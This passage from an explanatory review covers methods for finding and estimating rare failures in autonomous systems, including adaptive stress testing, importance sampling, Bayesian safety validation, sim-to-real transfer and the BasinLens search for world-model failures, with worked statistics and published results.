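The tests also treat every point in a box of settings as a plausible input with equal weight. In a simulator, some combinations of settings would be impossible, such as, perhaps, a school bus collecting children on a Sunday in July, and others would be very common. A map with 80% recall by volume could still miss failures in scenes that a car encounters every day.

The size of the failure region probably matters even more. The region fills 5% of the space in Gibson and colleagues' tests, and the region above the threshold fills 20% in six of Ngo and colleagues' eight tests. When 5% of inputs fail, 112 random calibration queries will almost certainly include at least one failure, and will include between five and six on average. If the region filled only 0.2% of the space, as the school buses do in the invented example, those queries would include no failures about 80% of the time.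 The second surrogate would then have no data from the region to use in correcting the first.

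## Simulator studies of agents: finding failures and estimating their frequency

The test functions in the last section gave one error for each point. An agent such as a driving system makes many decisions in a row, and whether it crashes can depend on a long sequence of events, such as when a child steps off the kerb and how large the car's sensor errors are in each tenth of a second afterwards. Testers usually study such agents in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and a program can check whether the agent failed. If they also know how probable each sequence is, they can estimate how often the agent would fail in use as well as find where it fails.

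### Three different tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the events that a tester controls *disturbances*. Let x be a sequence of disturbances and p(x) its probability in the real environment, which engineers take from data or expert judgement. The survey separates three tasks:

- *Falsification* means finding any x that makes the agent fail.
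- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the x with the highest p(x) among all those that make it fail.
- *Failure probability estimation* means finding P, the total probability of all the sequences that make it fail.

The answers can be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car fails in one scene that occurs with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and in 5,000 other scenes that each occur with a probability of one in a million. The first scene is the most likely failure, but it accounts for only 2% of the failure probability, so fixing it would reduce P from 0.51% to 0.50%. Falsification doesn't use p(x), so it counts any input the simulator allows as plausible.

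All three tasks need an exact definition of failure. In one example from the survey, a near mid-air collision occurs if two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A tester can turn this into a graded score by taking the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100) at each moment, then taking the lowest value over the whole flight. A negative score is a failure. Two aircraft that pass 800 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically score 300. If the horizontal distance is 510 feet instead, they score 10, so a search can rank the second flight as closer to failure. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate such a score, which here would be the horizontal distance.

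### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A search algorithm chooses a disturbance at every time step, the simulator moves the scene forward, and the algorithm receives a reward. In the form that Corso and colleagues give, the reward has three parts:

- log p(disturbance | current state) at every step before the end
- 0 when the agent fails
- a penalty if the simulation ends without a failure

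*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the miss distance as the usual penalty, so a near miss scores higher than a flight in which nothing came close. The penalty must outweigh the log probabilities, or the search would score best by choosing only ordinary disturbances and never causing a failure.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so a more likely sequence loses less reward. For example, if a car's distance sensor makes an independent, normally distributed error at each step, the log probability of an error of z standard deviations is −z²/2, apart from a constant. Ten errors of one standard deviation then reduce the reward by 5, while one error of five standard deviations reduces it by 12.5. If both lead to a crash, the ten small errors get the higher reward because they are about 1,800 times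 as likely (e^7.5).

Likelihood therefore acts as the plausibility constraint. The search may use a very unlikely event only if it finds no likelier way to cause a failure. This constraint depends on accurate probabilities. If fog makes a real sensor err in the same direction for several seconds, a model with independent errors would assign that run of errors far too low a probability, and the search would avoid it.

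The method needs very little access to the system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns only the likelihood of the disturbances and whether a failure occurred. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. The researchers reported them to the ACAS X team, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than the baseline system, TCAS, and concluded that ACAS X would be significantly safer. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than a tree search, and more efficiently.

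A search for the single most likely failure will usually keep finding the same one. An engineer can discover a serious problem this way but will learn little about the agent's other failures or how often it fails overall.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Adaptive stress testing can use the miss distance to guide its search towards a failure. If a simulation returns only "crash" or "no crash", the search has no guidance until the first crash, which takes about 1/P random tests on average to find, where P is the probability that a random test ends in a crash.

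Uesato and colleagues got round this in 2018 by learning from agents that failed more often. They tested a car in the racing game TORCS, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Each agent had gone through many versions during training, and the earlier versions had crashed or fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose) and the stage of training. The search then had three steps:

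1. Draw random starting conditions from the normal distribution, 1,000 for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Run the final agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and try again.

Because every candidate comes from the normal distribution, the search can't return an impossible track or pose. These are the results for five agents of each kind:

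| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Range over the five agents | 200 to 2,700 | 60,000 to 180,000 |
| Median episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Range over the five agents | 3 to 11 | 19 to 56 |
| Median time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Median time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
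| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a tester using random starts would have needed more episodes than training took for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The choice of 1,000 or 10,000 candidates was not critical. With a tenth as many, the medians rose to 23 and 173 episodes, still far fewer than random testing needed.

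A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts and was still not safe in general, so the tester had to go back to random testing for that agent.

The predictor relies on earlier agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues explain this with an idealised case in which the chance of failure is g(x) × h(agent), where g is the difficulty of the starting condition x and h is the weakness of the agent. Starting conditions then rank in the same order for every agent, so the predictor can learn g from the weaker agents' many failures. An error in h doesn't change which starting condition it ranks highest.

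A final agent may also have failures that its predecessors lacked. For instance, a car that has learned to drive faster might spin on a bend that an earlier version took slowly. Nothing in the predictor's training data would indicate that the bend is dangerous, and Uesato and colleagues accept that their approach would not be enough in such a case. The approach also requires the agent's training records, which Uesato's team had because they trained the agents. A school district that wanted to test a finished robotaxi would not have those records.

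Later versions weren't always more reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Testing guided by the predictor quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Turning hard tests into an honest estimate

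A search that picks hard cases will find failures far more often than users would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each failure.

Let r(x) be the chance that the agent fails from starting condition x. The failure probability is P = Σ p(x) r(x). A tester draws n starting conditions from a different distribution q(x), called the *proposal*, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

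where Cᵢ is 1 if query i ended in failure and 0 if not. A failure in a region that the tester sampled ten times too often counts for a tenth. The average value of one term is Σ q(x) × r(x) × p(x)/q(x), which equals P. The estimate is therefore right on average for any proposal that gives some chance to every input on which the agent can fail.

The choice of proposal affects the variance, which is

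(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² r(x)/q(x) − P²]

Only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ p√r)² = (Σ (p√r/√q) × √q)² ≤ (Σ p²r/q) × (Σ q) = Σ p²r/q

because the probabilities q add up to 1. The sum can't be smaller than (Σ p√r)², and it reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√r(x). The best proposal thus weights each input by how common it is, multiplied by the square root of its chance of failure.

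Here is an example with two cells:

| | Common cell | Rare cell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs, p | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Chance of failure, r | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| p√r | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Best proposal, q | 66% | 34% |
| Weight of a failure, p/q | 1.49 | 0.030 |

The true failure probability is 0.26%. In 1,000 random queries, a tester would see 2.6 failures on average, and the standard error of the estimate would be 62% of the true value. The best proposal sends 34% of the queries to the rare cell. The tester would then see about 84 failures, 32 times as many, and the standard error would fall to 18% of the true value. The variance would be about one-twelfth as large, so random testing would need about 12 times as many queries for the same accuracy.

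Sampling in proportion to p(x)r(x), without the square root, is no more precise than random testing. Putting q = pr/P into the variance formula gives (P − P²)/n, which is exactly the variance of random testing. The square root is easy to leave out because p(x)r(x) seems a reasonable choice, giving each cell queries in proportion to the failures it causes. It would send 96% of the queries to the rare cell and produce 93 times as many failures as random testing. But a failure in the common cell, though very unlikely, would have a weight of 26 and throw the estimate off, which eliminates the whole gain in precision.

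Uesato and colleagues proved the square-root rule and used it with their predictor. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate was much harder than finding a single fall, which took only 33 episodes with the same predictor.

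### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose there is a second rare region, again with a share of 0.01 and a failure chance of 0.25, but the predictor gives it the same failure chance as ordinary inputs, 0.0001. The true failure probability is now 0.51%. A proposal built from these predictions sends only 0.67% of queries to the second region.

With 200 queries, the tester has a 71% chance of seeing no failure from that region. The sample then contains about 17 failures, all from the region that the predictor had already identified, and the estimate is 0.25% with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. The tester would report a precise result, although the true value is more than four standard errors higher. In the other 29% of runs, the sample includes at least one failure from the second region, and its weight of 1.49 raises the estimate to 1% or more. The method is still right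 on average over many runs, but a tester usually does only one. If the predictor had given the second region a failure chance of exactly zero, every run would have underestimated P by about half.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured a case of this. They simulated a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it, and counted a lean of more than 45 degrees to either side as a failure. One of their baselines, a version of the *cross-entropy method*, learned a single distribution of pushes for every time step. The learned pushes went in only one direction, so the method missed falls to the other side. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, about what we would expect from missing one of two similar failure regions. They varied by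 only 5 percentage points over ten trials, about as little as those of the most accurate method in the comparison, so repeating the estimate would not have exposed the error.

The usual diagnostic, checking for large weights, would not have helped in the two-region example either. Corso and colleagues say that large weights are a sign of a poor proposal, but the largest weight in that example is 1.49 whether or not the second region contains failures.

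Other precautions are more useful. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests. It gives limited protection against rare failures, since 200 random tests would have only a 39% chance of finding a failure in the second region. They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure, which is safer than underestimating it. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that gives higher failure chances to poses unlike those in its training data.

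A tester can also measure *coverage*, meaning how well the queries fill the input space. One version in the survey by Corso and colleagues lays a grid with spacing δ over the space. It takes the distance from each grid point to the nearest query, capped at δ, and calculates

coverage = 1 − (average distance)/δ

Low coverage indicates that some regions have had no queries nearby, which can't be seen from the weights. With many settings, though, coverage will be low for any practical number of queries.

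### Proposals that depend on the situation

In a long simulation, the weight of a failure is the product of one factor per time step, so small errors in the proposal multiply. If each factor is 10% too high, the product over 200 steps is about 190 million times too high.

Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by making the proposal depend on the simulation's current state. Their network takes that state and returns a mean and a spread for the next disturbance. For the pendulum, it learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right, so it covered both kinds of fall.

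To train the network, they keep a set of simulated sequences and try to make it resemble the true distribution of failures. In each round, they generate new sequences with the current network. A new sequence replaces an old one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old sequences. They then fit the network to the updated set. Since the first rounds may contain no failures, they replace the sharp line between failure and success with a steep S-shaped curve, so that sequences close to failure also have some weight.

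They tested the method on four simulated systems, with 50,000 simulations per estimate. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | True failure probability | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0020% | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 0.0059% | 28% | 22% | 9% |
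| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0022% | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0066% | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" probabilities are estimates from 10 million random simulations each. For the pendulum, those simulations produced only about 196 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%. An error of 6% is within that uncertainty, so the comparison could not have shown a more accurate result. The comparison was possible only because the simulations took little compute, and a tester whose simulator needs much more would have no reference value.

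### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tackle all three tasks with one surrogate. Their systems return only pass or fail. They fit a Gaussian process to the results and pass its predictions through an S-shaped curve to get a failure chance m(x) between 0 and 1, with an uncertainty σ(x). Each round makes three queries, one from each of these rules:

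1. *Exploration* takes the input with the highest σ(x) × p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
2. *Boundary refinement* takes the input with the highest [m(x)(1 − m(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)^(1/αt). The product m(1 − m) is largest where the failure chance is 50%.
3. *Failure sampling* draws an input at random, in proportion to p(x), from those where m(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5.

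The exponent 1/αt favors inputs that are likely in use during the early rounds. It shrinks towards zero as t grows, so later rounds treat all inputs more equally and the search does not permanently exclude rare ones.

For a system that always gives the same result on the same input, Moss and colleagues then estimate the failure probability from the surrogate alone. They lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the input space and divide the total p(x) of the points that the surrogate classifies as failures by the total p(x) of all points. This takes no further queries, but any error in the surrogate's map directly affects the estimate.

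They tested the rules separately on a function with two square failure regions, using 90 queries and five runs for each version:

| Rules used | Queries that found a failure | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement without exploration gave an almost useless estimate of the failure probability, apparently because it concentrated on one failure region. Exploration alone found the fewest failures but estimated their probability about as well as the full method. Combining the rules gives the tester both many failures and a good estimate from the same queries.

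Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an aircraft's nose. A flight simulator produced the images from two settings, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. Their method found 571 failures in 999 queries, whereas random testing would have found about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after a little over 400 queries. Coverage was 0.68.

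Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so this result can't confirm that the estimate is accurate. The estimate also depends on the assumed pattern of flights, in which approach angles are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Moss and colleagues stress that learning this pattern from recorded flights would give a more realistic figure. The grid also limits the method, because ten settings with 500 values each would need about 10²⁷ points. At the time of the study, the method was supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

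*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, a more recent paper on self-driving cars, has a similar aim. Its method combines fast, rough simulators with slower, detailed ones. On real-world driving data, it found ten times as many issues as random testing or ordinary importance sampling, and it also estimated how often they occur.

### Failures that depend on context

All of these methods rely on a formula to identify failures. This works for collisions, but a formula is harder to write for behaviour that is wrong only in some contexts. For example, driving past a school bus is illegal if its stop arm is out but normal if the bus is parked and empty. A search that treats every pass as a failure would waste queries on parked buses.

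Parashar, Zhang and Li, in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, incorporate an expert's feedback into a probabilistic surrogate of where failures occur. The search uses this surrogate to look for varied failures instead of many copies of one. They designed the method for systems on which each evaluation uses a lot of resources, and tested it on robots that handle objects and on self-driving cars. Parashar (2025) released code that reproduces the simulated results for CARLA, a driving simulator, and Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a block.

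An expert can recognise failures that nobody wrote down in advance, but each query then also takes up the expert's time. Two experts might disagree about whether a hesitant stop beside a bus was a failure, so the boundary of the failure region can depend partly on which expert the tester asks.

### Active testing of an existing pool

Importance sampling works the same way when the inputs are already in a pool and most of the effort goes into checking the model's answers. If the pool has N examples, each makes up 1/N of it. A tester who picks example i with probability qᵢ gives any error there a weight of 1/(Nqᵢ), and the weighted average estimates the error rate for the whole pool.

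The square-root rule applies here too. Suppose a pool has 10,000 photographs, and the tester expects an error rate of 1% on 9,800 of them and 25% on the other 200. Under the best plan, the tester picks each of the 200 only five times as often as each of the others, although the expected error rate is 25 times as high. The variance falls by only about a fifth compared with random picking. The 12-fold gain in the two-cell example was possible because nearly all the failures there came from 1% of the inputs. Active testing helps much less when errors are common and spread out.

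Some methods use a surrogate instead of weights. In *ALT-MAS*, Ha, Gupta and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict the correct labels of unchecked examples, then calculate the tested model's accuracy as if those predictions were right. They next label the example whose unknown label adds most to the uncertainty of that estimate. On handwritten digits, this usually beat choosing examples to make the surrogate as accurate as possible, especially for measures of performance on a single digit, though they repeated each test only three times. Random selection did very well on a model that was already 92.8% accurate, so the method isn't always worth using. A surrogate that is wrong about a whole group of unchecked examples will also bias the result, with no weights to correct the bias.

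Choosing examples without either correction finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. In *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, Moss trained a classifier to pick handwritten digits that a model would probably get wrong. The model got about 24% of these picks wrong, compared with 6% of random picks, but the classifier missed 77% of the errors in the pool. The model's overall error rate was about 7%, so the 24% is not an estimate of it.

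### From the simulator to the road

Every probability so far is for failure in a simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked how well simulated results carried over to a real car.

Researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of a test track in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right at a junction as a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. The scenes varied in how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A program sampled these three settings, simulated each scene and recorded whether it met a formal definition of safety. The team then picked representative safe and unsafe scenes and repeated them on the track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

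Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% (five of eight) were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe, with no collisions. The simulator was therefore useful for deciding what to test on the track. But with only eight runs based on unsafe simulations, a 95% confidence interval for the share of failures that carry over to the track is about 24% to 91%. The study also covered only one car and one kind of scene.

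The 93.3% is more of a problem for estimating probabilities. Suppose that the failure probability in simulation is 0.5%, and that Fremont's two percentages apply to every scene. The real failure rate would be 0.5% × 62.5% + 99.5% × 6.7%, or about 7%, which is 14 times the simulated rate. Nearly all of it would come from scenes that the simulator classed as safe. The safe scenes tested on the track were not a random sample, so 7% is not an estimate for the real car. To estimate a rare failure probability, a simulator has to be wrong about the scenes it classes as safe even less often than the system fails. Importance sampling cannot correct this error, because its weights adjust only for how often the tester chose each scene.

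*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) tested controllers on real hardware after designing them in simplified simulations. The controllers failed in ways that the simulations had not shown. A failure predictor based only on simulation was 11% accurate in one example and 36% in the other. With a limited number of hardware runs, the paper's method reached 89% and 100%.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, modelled tests that focus on high-risk scenes and tests that accumulate ordinary miles, and found that neither is always better. They also give an example of formal reasoning about whether simulated and real results agree, which they call a first step towards statistically defensible safety claims.

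A tester can also use a simulator only to decide what to test on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) pairs the real target system with a proxy that is easier to test, such as a simulator, without assuming that a failure in one is a failure in the other. The method corrects the proxy's risk estimates with results from the target, and chooses each new test partly for severity and partly to explore regions with few tests so far. When the simulator is wrong, the tester may waste some queries or find a failure later, but every failure on the final list occurred in the target system.

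## Retesting the failures found in world models

Engineers wrote most of the simulators in the last section. A *world model* is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to simulate what will follow an action. A robot's *planner* can use it to compare many action sequences without moving the robot, then carry out the one with the best predicted result.

One bad forecast can make the planner choose the wrong plan even if the others are accurate. Suppose a robot is pushing a block towards a target. Plan A would leave the block 10 cm from the target and plan B would leave it 30 cm away. If the world model predicts 12 cm and 28 cm, the planner chooses A. If it predicts 12 cm and 5 cm, the planner chooses B. Overestimating both distances by 50 cm wouldn't change the choice, because only errors that differ between plans can change their order.

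*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that planners also tend to concentrate on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, even if such errors are rare in the data. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In each of 30 rounds, their planner used the model to predict the results of 300 action sequences, then kept the best 30 as the basis for the next round's 300. After every round, they carried out the current plan on 148 problems in which an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The plans succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but 39% after 30, although the predicted results kept improving.

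The cause was a fault in the training data that made the model predict that actions move the agent half as far as they do. The model's average error on validation data looked normal. The predicted result of a later plan gave almost no indication of whether it would fail (AUC 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing), so the only way to find out was to run it.

### Why the worst reading needs a second measurement

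A search for failures has a similar problem, because it reports the highest error it measured. Suppose 64 inputs all have a true risk of 1.0, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the highest of n standard normal readings:

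(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 64 this is 2.34, so the highest reading will be about 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.34 = 1.23. The tester would report an input 23% worse than normal, although all 64 are the same. With 12,016 inputs, the highest reading would be about 1.39.

This bias is often called the *optimizer's curse*. It is smaller when the inputs' true risks differ. If one of the 64 has a true risk of 1.5 and the rest 1.0, the highest reading will nearly always come from that input and will average about 1.5, its true risk. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, likewise report that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move apart. The tester doesn't know in advance whether the true risks differ.

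In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to planners. One of their planners scores 9,000 action sequences for each plan. If all the sequences were equally good and the model's errors were independent and normal, the chosen one would look about 3.8 standard deviations better than it is. This is only a rough guide, because real planners adapt their candidates as they go. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner's score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues calculated it from real outcomes, and 0.54 when they calculated it from the model's predictions.

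A held-out retest removes the selection bias, because the new measurement wasn't used to choose the input. The tester has to report that measurement whatever it is, since retesting 20 inputs and reporting only the worst result would bring the bias back.

Simulators can be noisy even when testers expect them not to be. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenes they ran in the simulator CARLA could give different results on different runs. The tested system can also cause results to vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that assigns lifts with a randomised algorithm, so the same test can produce different decisions.

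Repeated runs average out this kind of noise but don't expose a fault that the simulator reproduces every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore looks for failures that don't depend on the choice of simulator.

### How BasinLens searches

BasinLens is Shi and colleagues' method for finding failures in world models. In their August 2026 paper, they test it mainly on a world model called LeWorldModel that had learned PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a goal.

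An input is a starting position, described by six *typed* fields, each with a meaning and a list of allowed values. The fields are the horizontal and vertical positions of the pusher, the block and the goal. With five values each, they give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Shi and colleagues removed those in which the pusher and block, or the block and goal, were less than 80 pixels apart, which left 12,016 valid inputs.

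To query an input, the researchers run the task in the ordinary simulator with eight random seeds, numbers that fix the simulator's random choices. For each run, they compare the positions the world model predicted for the last forecast step with the real ones. The input's risk is the mean of the worst 40% of these errors, called the *conditional value at risk*. This measure draws attention to inputs that fail badly some of the time. Suppose one input has an error of 1.0 on all eight seeds, and another has 0.2 on six seeds and 3.4 on two. Both average 1.0. Rounding up, the worst 40% of eight errors is four of them, so the first input has a risk of 1.0 and the second has (3.4 + 3.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 1.8.

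The search works as follows:

1. Query three random inputs.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. Make a global list of the 16 unqueried inputs with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + 0.35σ.
4. Make a local list by taking the four worst inputs found so far and replacing one field at a time with each of its other allowed values. This gives at most 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 inputs.
5. Score every input on either list by its upper confidence bound, with small bonuses for coming from a bad input, being close to one, and being far from everything already queried.
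6. Query the input with the highest score and return to step 2.

The global list can include inputs from distant parts of the input space, while the local list contains inputs near known failures. Each local replacement is easy to describe, for example "the same scene with the goal further left". The Gaussian process uses only the distances between inputs. Moving the pusher by 60 pixels and moving the goal by 80 are each one step on their scales, so the process initially treats them as equally large changes, although one might matter far more.

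The search score also includes a large penalty if the pusher barely touches the block or the block barely moves. Otherwise the search could return scenes in which the task hardly takes place.

### Finding a high-risk input

Shi and colleagues ran each method 64 times and counted the runs that found at least one input with a score of 1.60 or more.

| Queries | Random search | Upper confidence bound | BasinLens |
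|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

With 64 queries, BasinLens clearly beat random search, but its lead over upper confidence bound search could be due to chance. In 18 pairs of runs only BasinLens reached the threshold, in nine only upper confidence bound search did, and in 37 the two had the same result. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to BasinLens would occur 6.1% of the time (one-sided p = 0.061). A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided splits in the other direction, would double this to about 12%. With 16 or 32 queries, upper confidence bound search was slightly ahead.

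Two other measures favour BasinLens more clearly. Averaged over 16 thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65, it succeeded in 57.2% of runs with 64 queries, against 47.4% for upper confidence bound search (p = 0.004). The highest score in a run averaged 1.572 for BasinLens, 1.547 for upper confidence bound search and 1.512 for random search. The choice of threshold matters a lot, because BasinLens reached 1.60 five times as often as random search even though the worst input it found scored only 4% higher on average.

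The random search result also shows roughly how rare these inputs are. If a share s of the library scores at least 1.60, the chance that 64 random queries include one is about 1 − (1 − s)⁶⁴. Setting this to 10.9% gives s ≈ 0.18%, or about 22 of the 12,016 inputs. This estimate is based on only seven successful runs, so the true number could plausibly be from about 9 to 45.

### Retests on new seeds

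The retest used a smaller library of 576 inputs and 32 queries per run. Over 128 runs, BasinLens selected 27 different inputs, and Shi and colleagues obtained complete results for 24 of them on 16 new seeds. The average risk was 1.311, only about 11% higher than the 1.186 for the simulator's default start on the same seeds. Still, the result indicates that the failures were not just due to chance.

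The average fell in the retest, as selection bias would predict. The highest search score averaged about 1.42 across 96 of these runs, compared with 1.311 in the retest. Part of the difference may come from the averaging, since an input selected in many runs counts many times in the 1.42 but only once in the 1.311. Rounding up also changes the risk measure slightly, from the worst four of eight errors in the search (50%) to the worst seven of 16 in the retest (44%), which would tend to raise the retest result. Comparing the retest result with the default start is fairer, because both used the same number of seeds.

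Shi and colleagues write in the main text that this test did not evaluate the other methods' selections, but a table in their appendix gives results for them. On the new seeds, selections from random search averaged 1.292 and those from upper confidence bound search averaged 1.278. So failures found by all three methods tend to repeat, and the retest gives little reason to prefer BasinLens. In such a small library, 32 random queries already cover 5.6% of the inputs.

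### Tests of neighbouring inputs

To test whether the failures extended beyond single starting positions, Shi and colleagues took the eight worst inputs that BasinLens had found in a library of 3,510. For each one, they tested every valid input that differed from it by one step in one field, again on 16 new seeds, and averaged the risk over the input and its neighbours. They did the same for eight inputs with middling scores and eight chosen at random.

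The neighbourhoods of the worst inputs had an average risk of 1.252, compared with 0.608 for the middling inputs and 0.546 for the random ones. Of the 12,870 ways to divide the 16 neighbourhoods of the worst and middling inputs into two groups of eight, the actual division gave the largest difference in average risk. Each of the eight worst inputs therefore had a riskier neighbourhood than any of the middling inputs.

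This is the strongest result in the paper. The steps are between 96 and 120 pixels on a board 512 pixels wide, so the high risk extends well beyond a single position. The result also held in separate runs with different seeds, though the gap was smaller (0.997 against 0.653 and 0.648).

Whether these neighbourhoods count as failure regions depends on the tolerance. If it were 1.60, the threshold in the discovery test, an average of 1.252 would be acceptable. If it were 1.0, the neighbourhoods would count as failure regions in the first set of runs but narrowly fail to qualify in the second. Shi and colleagues chose their thresholds to compare searches, and the task itself doesn't set a limit on acceptable prediction error. They also didn't test the neighbours of inputs found by the other methods, so the result doesn't show that BasinLens is better at finding failure regions.

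### Errors in the measurement itself

LeWorldModel predicts lists of internal numbers instead of positions, so Shi and colleagues trained a second network, called a *probe*, to read positions from these numbers. A large error could therefore come from the probe rather than from LeWorldModel. On ordinary held-out scenes, the probe misplaced the pusher by about 20 pixels and the block by about 9.

They checked this in another task, where an agent moves between two rooms. Changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted future position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The probe's error, measured on real scenes, rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, far too little to explain the increase. From the worse starting position, the predicted agent stopped after a few steps while the real one kept going.

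For another world model, DINO-WM, the team compared predicted and real image features directly, so they needed no probe. In 92 of 900 layouts with a wall, the real agent passed through the opening but the predicted one stayed on its original side. The layouts came from a list that prioritized certain cases, so 92 in 900 is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Where other searches did as well or better

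When only the pusher's starting position varied, BasinLens did slightly worse than upper confidence bound search, finding one of the worst 2% of inputs in 86.7% of runs compared with 87.5%. Local replacements add little when there is only one kind of field.

On a small grid of 431 combinations, random search with 32 queries found one of the worst 5% in 82.8% of runs, compared with 80.3% for BasinLens. BasinLens had been ahead with 16 queries, at 67.2% against 56.2%, so some of its runs probably got stuck around early finds. A variant that fitted a model with a term for every pair of fields reached 96.1%, and another that expanded around several bad inputs without the global list reached 96.3%. But Shi and colleagues did not use either variant in the main test, and someone testing a new system would not know in advance which version to choose.

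They also tested two world models of Atari games, Breakout and Pong, where an input consists mostly of a random seed and a few opening moves. In each of the four studies, either random search or an upper confidence bound rule had the best average, in one case by a negligible margin. Each study used either 16 queries and eight repetitions or six queries and four repetitions, which is too few to rank the methods reliably. On a maze task with 128 repetitions, a version of the local search found worse failures than random search with 4, 16 and 32 queries and was slightly behind with 8. Upper confidence bound search did worse than random search at all four query counts.

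The results for DINO-WM on PushT were more favourable to BasinLens. After 32 queries, the highest score averaged 2.908 for BasinLens and 2.863 for upper confidence bound search, and BasinLens also scored higher with a second library. No other group appears to have replicated the BasinLens results or published a reply.

### The effect on planning

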